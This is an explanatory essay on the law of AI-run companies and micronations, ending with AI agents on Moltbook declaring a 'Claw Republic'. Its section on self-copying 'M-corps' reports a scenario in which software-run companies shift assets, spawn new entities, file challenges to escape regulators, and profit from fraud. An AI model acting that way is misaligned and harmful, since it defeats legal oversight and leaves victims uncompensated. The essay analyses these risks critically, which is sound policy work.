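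Software can also have something to lose. An agent with a goal needs money and computers to pursue it, and a court can take those away from its company. The loss matters less if the agent can easily replace the company. A storage business with $5 million and thousands of loyal customers is harder to replace than a company the agent registered yesterday. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes an extreme case of a disposable company, a "suicidal corporation" that another company creates to carry out a task, legal or not, and that then ceases to exist.

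LoPucki suggests that human founders could abuse the same technique to limit their own liability, by transferring software to a company and giving up control when they launch it. This wouldn't protect a founder who knew the software would defraud people, but it would help one who was only careless, if the victims couldn't prove the carelessness.

LoPucki also argues that competition between states discourages strict regulation. A company can change its home jurisdiction quickly, so a state that required human managers might lose its software-run companies to another state. States also earn fees from registrations, which gives them a reason not to be strict. The law professor Roberta Romano called this competition the "genius of American corporate law" in 1993, because it makes states responsive to investors. LoPucki answers that company law also affects people who never chose to deal with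 the company, and he predicts a race to "no meaningful regulation at all".

Events since 2018 partly support LoPucki. Brensing counts the 2021 ownership reporting law among the rules that partly answer LoPucki's concerns, but that law no longer covers companies formed in the United States. Delaware's AIC draft, however, is stricter than the state's ordinary LLC law, which isn't what a race to deregulate would produce. Founders could still choose the ordinary LLC, though.

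*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) treats loss of control as a smaller risk. It argues that humans have fundamental rights no state may revoke, but companies exist only because governments create them, and governments can dissolve them. This is a good answer to the objection that closing an AI-run company would violate its rights, but a weaker answer to LoPucki, because dissolving a company doesn't delete its software. Most US courts also refuse to dissolve a company formed in another state. By the time a court in the right state acted, the agent could have moved the business to a new company.

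### One business split into 100 companies

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has built an economic model of who bears the cost when an AI-run company causes harm. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he uses it to examine when such companies can have limited liability while somebody still has enough reason to prevent accidents.

Zucca first notes that these companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that Ruth has $10 million invested in a storage business with 100 separate servers, and a fault on one of them destroys files worth $2 million.

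| | One company | 100 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Money in each company | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Paid to the victims | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Victims' unpaid losses | Nothing | $1.9 million |
| Money left in Ruth's companies | $8 million | $9.9 million |

The business, the fault and the total investment are the same in both columns. The difference in paperwork alone saves Ruth $1.9 million that would otherwise go to the victims.

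Splitting the business also makes accidents more likely. Suppose a fault like this happens once every four years on average, and Ruth could prevent it by spending $200,000 a year on backups. The fault does an average of $500,000 in damage a year, so the backups are worth buying. With one company, Ruth would bear that whole cost, so she would buy them. With 100 companies, she would bear only $25,000 a year on average, so she would save money by leaving the files at risk.

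A minimum capital rule would not necessarily stop Ruth. If the law required $100,000 per company, all 100 of her companies would comply. Requiring several servers in each company wouldn't help much either. With five servers per company, she would have 20 companies holding $500,000 each, and the victims would still lose $1.5 million. In Zucca's model, companies made up of a few units likewise keep most of the liability shield.

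If each company had to hold at least $2 million in capital, it could pay for the fault in full, but someone with $20,000 and one server could no longer start a storage company. The capital rule in Delaware's AIC draft also applies to each company separately, so it could have a similar weakness if the state set the minimum low.

Human owners were dividing businesses among many small companies to limit their liability long before AI agents existed. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi alleged that its owner had split his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable. Software makes the technique much cheaper because an agent can form the companies and keep their accounts without a lawyer or bookkeeper for each one.

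### Companies that fail together

Insurance normally covers losses too large for a small company to pay. It works because most accidents are unrelated, so the premiums of companies that have no accident pay for the few that do. Zucca also argues that many AI-run companies would use the same underlying model. A single defect could make all of them cause harm at once.

Suppose each of Ruth's 100 companies has a 1 in 400 chance of a $2 million fault each year. If the faults are unrelated, the companies will together have one every four years on average. An insurer with $4 million could cover two faults in a year, which would be enough to pay every claim in about 99.8 percent of years.

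Now suppose the only danger is a defect in the model, which affects every company or none. In 399 years out of 400 nothing happens, and in the remaining year all 100 companies lose their customers' files. The average cost is still $500,000 a year, but it all comes from a single loss of $200 million. An insurer with $4 million could pay only 2 percent of that loss.

Insurers can sometimes meet capital rules without setting aside any money for this danger. Zucca gives the example of a standard that requires enough capital to survive 99.5 percent of years. In Ruth's case, the insurer would need $4 million if the faults were unrelated, but nothing if they all came from one defect, because the disaster happens in only 0.25 percent of years. Fixing the defect would not reduce the capital required, so the rule would create no incentive to fix it.

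The model's developer is in the best position to fix such a defect, but under current rules it bears only a small part of the harm. Zucca compares this to securitization, in which a lender bundles loans and sells them to investors. The developer passes risk to the victims as the lender passes it to investors, except that the victims never agreed to buy anything and can't work out what the risk should cost.

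Securitization rules commonly make the lender keep at least 5 percent of the risk, so that it has some reason to avoid bad loans. Zucca uses that figure to show how far current practice is from the model, in which the developer has to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies can't pay. If nobody can observe how carefully the developer works, it has to bear the full harm from its defects. If Ruth's companies put their combined $10 million towards the $200 million loss, the victims would still be owed $190 million, an average of $475,000 a year. A developer that had to pay 5 percent of that would save less than $24,000 a year by removing the defect.

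Zucca accepts that limited liability could still work for AI-run companies if courts added up the liability of all the companies under common control, and if developers paid for defects in their models and held enough capital to do so. Regulators would also have to judge capital rules by whether they encourage care, not just by whether companies stay solvent.

### Companies that copy themselves

Ruth splits her business to pay less after an accident. *The Rights Monster*, by Erik Hoel of the research group Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, describes software that creates many companies for another reason, to escape regulators.

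A machine corporation, or M-corp, is a company run by software without human control. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator goes after one of them, the group immediately files court challenges, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them.

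Most US states let creditors reverse a transfer that a debtor made to keep assets from them, and a judge can freeze accounts while a case continues. But creditors have to trace the money first. If software can empty an account in seconds and open another before the hearing, a remedy that takes months may recover very little.

Hoel and Aguirre also argue that fines deter an M-corp less than the law deters a business with human managers. Suppose a fraud would earn $1 million, and the company has a 20 percent chance of getting caught and paying a $3 million fine. The expected fine is $600,000, so the fraud is profitable on average. Human managers would make the same calculation but would also have to consider the risk of prison. Hoel and Aguirre conclude that M-corps look "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery".

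The gap between the two kinds of company is smaller for offences that normally lead only to fines. It is also smaller if a human set up the M-corp to commit the fraud, because prosecutors can charge that person.

Anyone bringing a case against an M-corp would have trouble proving what the company intended. If a company has human staff, a litigant can look for an incriminating email or a witness. An M-corp's reasons might be somewhere in millions or billions of pages of logs, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. Delaware's AIC draft would partly address this by letting a court presume what the agent knew and intended.

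Hoel and Aguirre object more broadly to giving AI systems almost any rights. They expect a few rights to lead to demands for more, until humans have lost power to a "rights monster". Companies in the United States can already spend money to influence elections, and Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that software which runs a company "inherits all those rights too". AI systems can also argue for their own rights, and people identify with them more readily than with companies. If AI systems ever got the vote, they could outnumber human voters by copying themselves.

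The word "inherits" overstates the law. If Larder's agent decides to donate to a campaign, the donation comes from Larder, and Ruth can replace the agent without taking away any right it had. Hoel's argument is stronger for a memberless company, where the difference between the company's rights and the agent's would matter much less because nobody would have Ruth's power.

The prediction that a few rights will lead to many is harder to judge. Companies have had legal rights for centuries and still can't vote, and at least four states have passed laws against AI personhood. But those laws don't stop an ordinary company from following a program's instructions, and no company has ever been able to campaign for itself without people.

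### Brensing's company with a human above it

Brensing wants AI systems to gain experience running companies, but under a human who can veto their decisions or shut them down. The planned pilot would use a limited company in Cyprus, where one company can be the director of another. A human-controlled holding company could therefore own the company that the AI system runs and serve as its director.

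Brensing's rules for suspending the system are more detailed than those in most proposals. A crime, a serious data breach or unexplained departures from the company's stated purpose would suspend its autonomy immediately. Repeated complaints, or too little income to keep going, would lead to a review. The company would publish quarterly reports, have an outside audit every year and keep tamper-resistant logs of its important decisions. Brensing was still developing the pilot when the proposal appeared, so nobody yet knows how the veto works in practice.

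The design is better at stopping the system than at compensating its victims. Brensing describes the holding company as bearing "ultimate legal liability", but a parent company doesn't normally owe its subsidiary's debts. The exception for owners who use a company to evade their obligations wouldn't cover an honest accident. To bear that liability, the holding company would have to guarantee the operating company's debts and have the money to pay them.

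The plan for the profits also weakens the case for the design. Half would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including on the possible recognition of artificial entities, and half would stay in the company. The spending would leave less money for victims. It also closely fits Hoel and Aguirre's prediction, since a company run by software would be paying for a campaign about the legal status of software.

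### Which remedy fixes which failure

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital for each company | Companies with no money at all | Splitting, unless the minimum is very high |
| Compulsory insurance | Unrelated accidents that are too large for a small company | Shared failures too large for the insurer |
| Owner liability across all of an owner's companies | Splitting | Companies without an owner, and owners without money |
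| Developer liability | Defects in a shared model | Harm caused by how a business uses a sound model |
| A required human controller | Software that nobody can stop, and crimes with nobody to prosecute | Victims' losses, if the controller is poor |

For ordinary accidents, insurance is much cheaper than holding capital. To cover a $2 million fault at each of her 100 companies, Ruth would have to set aside $200 million. Insurance for the same faults would cost about $500,000 a year, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. If the insurer lowered the premium for companies with good backups, Ruth would again have a reason to spend $200,000 on backups. But insurance works only while the faults are unrelated, so it would have to be combined with developer liability.

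Developers already face some legal risk. In 2025, the chatbot company Character.AI asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old user. It argued that product liability law did not apply because its chatbot was a service. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the judge did not accept this argument. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the company was to blame. In California, since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm on its own, though victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

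Argentina's government has proposed a bill for "non-human corporations" that would require each one to have a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). The promoter would gain nothing by splitting the business into several companies, because the same person would owe the debts of all of them. But this would help victims only if the promoter had money, and a founder could pay somebody with no savings to take the role.

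Hoel and Aguirre want each company to have an identifiable human behind it who controls it in practice and answers for its conduct. They acknowledge that they have not worked out how to stop people from selling their names for this purpose. They also want a national register that links each AI agent to a human supervisor. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes enforcing a similar rule through identity checks. The system would treat a company or program as dormant if the chain of control behind it didn't end in a human or another accountable party. This would catch two companies that own each other, but a paid nominee could still pass unless somebody checked who made the decisions.

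LoPucki's objection that a company can move to another jurisdiction applies to all of these rules. Hoel and Aguirre suggest using international anti-money-laundering standards to cut M-corps off from banks wherever they register. They leave open how far one jurisdiction can restrict companies formed in another.

Some remedies avoid much of that problem. Ohio could require anyone who sells storage there to carry insurance, and because that rule regulates the business, Ohio could apply it to a Marshall Islands company too. A requirement for a human controller, by contrast, could fall under the internal affairs rule, which would leave it to the company's home jurisdiction. Ohio would still have to find a way to enforce the insurance rule, and a company with no staff or property in the state could ignore it for as long as it could keep taking customers' money.

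## How states and courts have treated micronations

All of those rules come from existing states. A group could try to escape them by claiming to govern itself, as the AI agents of the self-declared Claw Republic do. Humans have made similar claims for decades by founding micronations, self-declared states that no established state recognizes. Hobbs and Williams (2021) estimate in *Micronations* that about 100 are active. Many are jokes, art projects or protests, but some founders have built islands or gone to court to defend their claims.

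### The four criteria of statehood

Lawyers usually start with the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933). Under Article 1, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Few states are parties to the convention, as the textbook chapter *International Legal Persons* points out, but no other definition is more widely accepted.

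The Montevideo criteria set no minimum size. Vatican City is a state with only about 800 people on 0.17 square miles. A state also doesn't cease to exist when its government collapses. In *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, Vijai Kumar (2024) criticizes the criteria as rigid, while Hobbs and Williams call them flexible. Both are partly right, because governments apply the criteria loosely to existing countries and more strictly to newcomers. Somalia remained a member of the United Nations through years without a working government after its collapse in 1991, but a new claimant in that condition would have had little chance of joining.

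Micronations usually fail because they don't control their territory. The international lawyer James Crawford, whose work Hobbs and Williams draw on, argues that a state's government must be in general control of its territory, to the exclusion of others. Suppose Ruth, the founder of the storage company Larder, moves into a warehouse with 20 friends and declares independence. The warehouse has clear boundaries, people live in it, and they can elect a president. But the police can still enter with a warrant and the tax office can send a bill, so the existing state still governs the warehouse.

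### Two theories of recognition

Recognition is an existing state's acceptance that another body is a state or government. Under the declaratory theory, recognition only acknowledges a state that already exists. Article 3 of the convention reflects this view by making a state's political existence "independent of recognition by the other states". The constitutive theory holds that recognition helps to create the state, so a body that nobody recognizes is not yet a state, even if it governs well.

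One problem with the constitutive theory is that a new country recognized by 90 governments but not by 100 others would be a state only to the 90. A hostile neighbour could also deny it any rights by withholding recognition.

The declaratory theory avoids these problems but doesn't fit everything that governments do. Taiwan has an effective government, but most countries don't recognize it as a state. Many governments kept treating Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as states during the Soviet annexation, although the three had lost control of all their territory. The theories also overlap in practice, because a body can hardly have relations with other states if none of them will deal with it. Crawford accepts that in borderline cases recognition can be good evidence that a body meets the criteria.

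Company founders don't face this uncertainty, because registration is enough to create a company. No office registers states, and the closest equivalent is admission to the United Nations. Admission requires a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and a recommendation from the Security Council, which any of the five permanent members can block.

Most micronations would fail under either theory, because they have neither recognition nor control of territory.

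### Somaliland and the Order of Malta

Somaliland declared independence from Somalia in 1991, and no member of the United Nations recognized it until Israel did in December 2025. But it is not a micronation in the usual sense, because its government controls most of the territory it claims, where millions of people live. It was also independent for five days in 1960, between the end of British rule and its union with the rest of Somalia.

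Hobbs and Williams define micronations as self-declared nations that imitate states but have no basis in domestic or international law. This definition excludes places like Somaliland and covers a farmer who declares his land a nation, but it also means that no micronation can be a state. Anyone assessing a particular claim still has to work out whether it has a legal basis.

The Order of Malta, by contrast, has wide recognition but almost no land. This Catholic order, founded in 1048, once ruled Rhodes and later Malta, and now has two buildings in Rome. When Hobbs and Williams wrote, it had diplomatic relations with 107 states and permanent observer status at the United Nations, and it issued its own passports, stamps and coins. International law treats it as a legal person for some purposes, although it isn't strictly a state because it no longer governs any territory.

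The Sovereign Military Order of Malta is the best precedent for a landless group that wants international rights, but it is very hard to copy. The order governed territory for centuries before losing it, and its diplomatic relations depend on the consent of each government involved. A new group can print its own passports, but governments don't have to accept them.

### Sealand

Sealand is a British anti-aircraft platform from the Second World War, about seven miles off the coast of Suffolk. Its deck measures 120 by 50 feet, and *Prince Leonard Prepares for War* notes that it has no farmland and very little habitable space. Roy Bates, a former army major who had run a pirate radio station, occupied it and declared it a principality on 2 September 1967.

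*Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) uses government files to reconstruct Britain's response. Officials tried to buy Bates out in August 1967, offering £5,000, but he asked for £90,000. In May 1968, his son Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a ship whose crew was working on a nearby buoy, and prosecutors charged both father and son under the Firearms Act.

The case failed that October. Justice Chapman held that the Firearms Act applied only within Britain's ordinary territorial limits. The platform was outside them, since British waters then extended only three miles. He said Parliament could make it a crime for a British subject to carry a gun in Buenos Aires, but he did not think it had done so.

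Chapman decided only whether an English court could hear charges under one statute, not whether Sealand was independent, though Sealand's supporters treat the ruling as recognition of its independence. The same reasoning would have protected someone who fired a gun on any other disused platform and made no claim to sovereignty. Chapman also said that Parliament could legislate for British subjects anywhere, which would include the Bates family.

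In November 1968, officials concluded that Bates was "doing no actual harm" and that nothing justified using force or passing a special law to remove him. Government lawyers drafted such a law anyway, but Parliament never enacted it. A legal opinion written for Sealand's supporters in 1975 argued that Britain had a duty to object and, having failed to do so, could hardly deny that it had recognized Sealand. This argument is weak because silence can count against a state in a boundary dispute with another state, but Sealand first had to show that it was a state.

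In 1978, a German court considered whether Sealand was a state. Alexander Achenbach, who had drafted Sealand's constitution, wanted the city of Aachen to confirm that he was no longer German. Under German law at the time, people who voluntarily acquired another citizenship generally lost their German one, so his case depended on whether Sealand was a state that could have citizens. The questions listed in the law report, *In Re Duchy of Sealand*, cover territory, population and government.

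On 3 May 1978, the Administrative Court of Cologne held that Sealand was not a state. The court reasoned that state territory had to be a natural part of the earth's surface, which ruled out a platform on concrete pillars, even pillars resting on the seabed. It also found that Sealand's people lacked the communal life required of a state's people, since their connection to Sealand was mainly commercial.

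The number of people who lived on Sealand is uncertain. Quimbee's *In re Duchy of Sealand*, a summary for law students, gives 106 inhabitants, of whom 30 to 40 were permanent. Grimmelmann found far fewer, with only Michael Bates and one other man aboard for months in the late 1960s. The court rejected the claim to statehood even on the higher numbers. Its ruling on population is harder to defend than its ruling on territory, because many residents of Vatican City are also there for work.

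That August, a group connected to Achenbach seized the platform. Roy Bates retook it by helicopter and held Achenbach's lawyer, Gernot Pütz, for about six weeks. The German embassy sent an official to check on Pütz and protested to Britain. When Britain replied that the imprisonment was outside its jurisdiction, the embassy sent a formal note calling it "in a way an act of piracy" by British citizens, rather than treating it as the act of another government's court. Sealand's supporters describe the official's visit as diplomatic recognition, a kind of argument that the blog post *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV* calls "gotcha" recognition.

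On 1 October 1987, Britain extended its territorial waters to 12 miles, which put Sealand's platform inside them. Sealand replied that it was already sovereign. International law favours Britain, because under the law of the sea, no one can claim part of a country's continental shelf without that country's consent. Britain still leaves the platform alone. When the platform caught fire in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter rescued the guard.

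Sealand was most useful as a legal shelter to a business called HavenCo. In 2000, its American founders installed computer servers on the platform to store material that other countries banned. The cheapest plan cost $750 a month in 2001, and one founder estimated that storage there cost about ten times as much as on land. HavenCo needed Sealand's law to be permissive and the Bates family to keep its promises.

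After a few years, the family became worried about Sealand's image and removed the original directors. According to Hobbs and Williams, it then adopted rules consistent with international and European Union law. Grimmelmann reports an allegation that Sealand nationalized HavenCo. The company had rejected the authority of national courts over what happened on the platform, so it was badly placed to ask one for help.

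### Artificial islands near Florida, Italy and Tonga

Other founders tried to build territory in the sea. Triumph and Long Reefs lie about four and a half miles off Florida, outside what were then US territorial waters. Louis Ray wanted to turn them into the Grand Capri Republic. A rival group, the Atlantis Development Corporation, planned a country called Atlantis, Isle of Gold. Its budget included $1 million for a government palace and congress and $2.5 million for a post office, stamp department and other offices.

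Atlantis began installing buildings in 1963, but a hurricane washed three of them out to sea. Ray started dredging in March 1965, and the US government sued him the next month. At the trial he described his plan to occupy and defend the reefs, then asked whether he and four investors were a nation.

In 1969, Judge Fulton of the federal district court held that the reefs were not islands, because an island is naturally formed land that stays above the average high tide, and the sea covered these reefs completely at that level. They were therefore part of the seabed on the US continental shelf, and nobody could build on them without a permit from the Army. Fulton rejected the government's claim that the builders had trespassed, because the United States did not own the reefs.

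The appeal court gave the government more. In *United States of America v. Louis M. Ray*, Ainsworth (1970) held that the United States did not have to own the reefs to get a permanent injunction. The 1958 convention on the continental shelf gave it the exclusive right to explore the shelf and exploit its resources, and the building work was killing the coral. Ainsworth added that the United States obviously had an important interest in preventing a new sovereign nation so close to Florida.

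Neither judge discussed the four criteria of statehood, because the builders had no right to use the seabed. The Atlantis group was able to defend its claim to the reefs in court only because it was also a Bahamian company, and the country it wanted to found could not go to court itself.

Italy dealt with a similar claim in 1968, when two of its citizens built a platform in the Adriatic, about 300 metres outside Italian territorial waters, and declared it the Republic of Rose Island. The harbour office in Rimini ordered its demolition. The builders appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, arguing that the Geneva Convention on the High Seas gave individuals as well as states the right to use the open sea. In November 1969, the court held that the convention set out Italy's rights and duties towards other countries and gave the builders no rights. Italy destroyed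 the platform.

The Republic of Minerva stood on two reefs south of Tonga, with no coastal state nearby. Michael Oliver, a wealthy property developer from Nevada, wanted a country with no taxes or welfare, and in 1971 his group shipped sand from Australia to raise the submerged reefs above the sea. The group declared independence on 19 January 1972, minted coins and chose a provisional president.

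Several Pacific governments feared that other reefs would attract similar projects and raised the matter at a regional meeting with Australia and New Zealand. They eventually accepted Tonga's claim to the reefs. A small group of Tongan soldiers arrived to assert it, and Oliver's followers left later that year. Minerva had a nominal government but no settled population, and it could not keep anyone else out.

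### Hutt River

Leonard Casley's territory was his farm of about 75 square kilometres in Western Australia. In 1969 he was preparing to harvest roughly 6,000 acres of wheat when the state government introduced quotas that allowed him to sell the wheat from only 100 acres. After his complaints failed, he sent the authorities a notice of secession on 21 April 1970. He argued that the Magna Carta and the Atlantic Charter allowed people threatened with economic ruin to form a "self-preservation government", but he did not say which passages allowed this.

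He received no reply, and two years later he declared a new state, Hutt River, with himself as Prince Leonard. In December 1977, he declared war on Australia by telegram and announced peace two days later. Australia ignored both messages. He claimed that under the Geneva Conventions a nation undefeated in war was entitled to respect, and that Australia therefore had to recognize Hutt River.

The Australian government let Leonard Casley, the founder of the Hutt River micronation, keep his flag and title but enforced its tax laws. In 2007, a judge of Australia's highest court called the argument that Hutt River was outside the tax system "fatuous, frivolous and vexatious". In 2017, a Western Australian judge called similar arguments "gobbledygook" and said that people may declare themselves sovereign at home but must still pay tax.

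Casley did pay rates to the local council for many years, but he described them as a gift. When he died in February 2019, he was in a dispute with the tax office over about A$3 million. His son Graeme dissolved the principality in August 2020, after the pandemic had cut off its income from tourists, and the family planned to sell the farm to pay the debt. Hutt River had fewer than 20 residents, but a much larger population would not have saved it, because Australia governed the land throughout.

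### Liberland

On 13 April 2015, the Czech politician Vít Jedlička declared the Free Republic of Liberland on about three square miles of land that no country seemed to want, beside the Danube between Croatia and Serbia. The two countries disagree about their border. Croatia says the land is Serbian, because claiming it would mean accepting a border that gives Serbia much larger areas elsewhere. Serbia said that Liberland would not affect its border.

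Jedlička argues that the land is *terra nullius*, meaning that it belongs to no state and anyone may claim it. This is the strongest legal argument any of these founders has made, but it has a serious weakness, because a dispute between Croatia and Serbia over which of them the land belongs to doesn't leave it free for a third party to claim.

Hobbs and Williams accept that a micronation could become a state without recognition if it lawfully occupied unclaimed land and built a working government there. Croatia has prevented Liberland from doing this. Its police have blocked access and detained supporters, who have had to pay fines for crossing the border illegally. Croatia also banned Jedlička from entering, and in 2023 Croatian authorities dismantled a small settlement supporters had built. Liberland has had about 500,000 online citizens, but they aren't a permanent population if they can't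 live there. It established relations with Somaliland in 2017, but no country recognized Somaliland at that time either.

### Claims to statehood without land

The Russian-Azerbaijani scientist Igor Ashurbeyli announced Asgardia in October 2016 as a "space kingdom" based on satellites instead of land. It has a constitution, and in June 2018 its 250,000 citizens elected a parliament. Ashurbeyli hoped a new state would be free of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires governments to authorize and supervise what private groups do in space.

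In practice, Asgardia depended on existing states. It has worked from Vienna through an Austrian nonprofit. A US cargo mission launched from Virginia in November 2017 carried its satellite, which was too small to hold a population, into space. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it, so Asgardia's parliament, elected online, could not make the satellite Asgardian territory.

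The Grand Duchy of Westarctica claims an area of Antarctica larger than Mongolia. Its founder, Travis McHenry, argues that the Antarctic Treaty stops countries, but not individuals, from making new claims. In 2001, he wrote to the treaty's 12 original signatories to claim Marie Byrd Land for himself, and they ignored him. Even if the treaty doesn't forbid his claim, it doesn't make him the owner, and nobody lives there for him to govern. Westarctica later became a registered nonprofit in California. The nonprofit is a legal person, but that doesn't require anyone to recognize the grand duchy.

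Bitnation, founded in 2014, presented itself as a voluntary nation on a blockchain, where users could record marriages and agreements. Such a record might help prove what two people agreed and when, but a couple would be legally married only if their marriage was valid under an existing state's law.

### What declarations, passports and stamps achieved

Hobbs and Williams find that governments ignore some micronations and use force against others, but always insist that their own law applies. The table compares the main cases. Only the Cologne court worked through the criteria of statehood, so the second column's entries for the other cases are inferences from the facts.

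| Claim | What it lacked | What the neighbouring state did | Whether its founders treated toleration as recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealand | Natural territory and a people | Britain left it alone after 1968, then extended its waters | Yes |
| Grand Capri and Atlantis | Land above the high tide | The United States got an injunction | No, it never tolerated them |
| Rose Island | Natural territory and control | Italy destroyed it | No, Italy never tolerated it |
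| Minerva | A population and control | Tonga sent soldiers | No, Tonga never tolerated it |
| Hutt River | Control | Australia ignored the claim but collected tax | Yes |
| Liberland | A population and control | Croatia blocked access | No, Croatia never tolerated it |

Sealand is a partial exception to the pattern, because British firearms law did not apply there in 1968. The states that acted quickly were mostly responding to new structures at sea, which could have affected control of reefs and coastal waters. Sealand and Hutt River lasted longer because their neighbours had little reason to act.

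Founders can treat almost any reply as a success. They can take a government's silence as consent, a clerk's acknowledgement of their letter as recognition, and a prosecution as a chance to be heard in court. Stuart Hill, who declared a micronation on the Scottish island of Forvik, called it "a win-win situation". But if every possible response counts as confirming a claim, those responses can't help a court decide whether the claim is true.

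Documents issued by micronations have had legal effects, though rarely the intended ones. Luxembourg arrested Achenbach in 1976 over his Sealand activities, and he argued unsuccessfully that Sealand was sovereign. In July 1978, a court fined him and two others about £500 each for selling Sealand stamps and coins without a licence. Sealand's stamps are not valid postage in other countries because Sealand doesn't belong to the Universal Postal Union.

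Registration with Sealand also failed to protect a ship from US law. In 1988, the American broadcaster Allan Weiner registered a pirate radio ship with Sealand and anchored it off Long Island. The US government obtained a restraining order within three days of the first broadcast. Weiner had also taken out a fishing licence in Maine, and the judge treated the ship as American.

The closest thing to a real benefit is a 1984 letter, found by Grimmelmann, telling Michael Bates that he did not owe British social security contributions for the time he lived on Sealand. The most likely explanation is that the platform was then outside British waters, in which case he would have been exempt even if Sealand had never claimed to be a state. By 2000, after Britain had extended its territorial waters, the tax authority was saying that Sealand was under British jurisdiction.

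Outsiders can be worse off if they take a micronation's documents seriously. The artist Lars Vilks founded Ladonia in 1996 to protest against a Swedish order to demolish his sculptures, and he let people apply for citizenship online. In 2002, migrants and refugees began applying because they believed Ladonia was a real country and might offer a way into Europe.

Some founders want statehood so they can go to court. In 2004, activists landed on an uninhabited island about 200 nautical miles off Queensland and founded the Gay and Lesbian Kingdom of the Coral Sea Islands (Hobbs and Williams, *Micronations and Statehood*, 2021). Its emperor, Dale Anderson, hoped sovereignty would let gay people bring cases before an international court. Only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice, and no government recognized the kingdom. Anderson dissolved it in 2017, when Australia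 legalized same-sex marriage.

Sealand also tried and failed to bring a case against Luxembourg at the International Court of Justice. The rulers of Snake Hill, a micronation in New South Wales that began with a dispute with a bank, could not bring a case there either. But Princess Paula of Snake Hill appeared often in the New South Wales courts between 2011 and 2014. She could do so without a principality because Australian law already treated her as a person.

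## AI agent collectives that claim to govern themselves

AI agents announced the Claw Republic online in late January 2026. Unlike Princess Paula, its citizens had no legal status of their own.

### The Claw Republic

Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents post and humans watch. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's files, email and the web and lets the model work unattended. After five days the site claimed 1.5 million agents and had nearly 15,000 forums, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*.

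One of those forums was the Claw Republic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude created it as the "first government & society of molts" and posted a manifesto. The agents are called "molts" because lobsters molt and OpenClaw has a lobster theme. The blogger topherhunt, in *72 hours of AI civilization*, describes a constitutional republic with a draft bill of rights, which was probably the same project. Practice Source's *When Bots Start Building Their Own Communities* also mentions agents drafting a constitution. Nadhamuni (2026) wrote in an Indian newspaper article, *MoltBook*, that the agents planned "a new sovereign state".

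Nobody appears to have published the republic's membership or reported that it ever enforced a rule. It may have had very few members. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, written after the site's first weekend, describes "a graveyard of abandoned projects", most of them supported only by the agent that started them. Two religions had tens or hundreds of followers. Three agents planned to strike on 1 March by switching to open-source models for 24 hours, but nobody seems to have reported that the strike took place.

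Agents did put some pressure on one another. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found evidence of "selective social regulation" in how they responded to posts that gave instructions. But the power to delete spam and hide troublesome accounts belonged to the site's AI moderator, which Schlicht had set up.

Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). A few days later the site had new terms of service, which Digital Today quotes as stating that "AI agents are not granted legal rights". *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* explains that users became solely responsible for whatever their agents did or failed to do. A website could not have given agents legal rights, but the change shows that the company controlled Moltbook's rules and could rewrite them without a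 vote in the Claw Republic. The site is still running, and no later activity by the republic seems to have attracted notice.

### How far humans directed the agents

If a person told an agent to found a republic, the founding is evidence about that person more than about AI agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how common such prompting was from the timing of agents' posts. OpenClaw wakes agents on a schedule, so an agent should post at fairly even intervals unless its owner keeps stepping in.

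Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.3. Li classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced.

The data covered 226,938 posts over fourteen days. Of the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times, Li classified 15.3 percent as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six themes that made headlines, including the religion Crustafarianism and the manifestos against humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The Claw Republic was not among the six, so its founder may or may not have been following a prompt.

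The 15.3 percent figure is probably too low. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, and that the agent may or may not post. An agent that posted at random on one waking in ten, with nobody prompting it, would score about 0.95, which Li treats as ambiguous. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three wakings out of four. Random posting of this kind wouldn't normally produce a score above 1, so it is less likely to explain the 54.8 percent. However, an agent would also look irregular if its owner closed their laptop every night.

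Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents back in. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent of the agents posting were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent overall. That fits the theory that attentive owners came back first. But Li also reports that autonomous agents rose to 47.9 percent of those active over the next few days, and attributes this to scheduled agents needing no manual reconfiguration, which can't be right if the reset locked everybody out.

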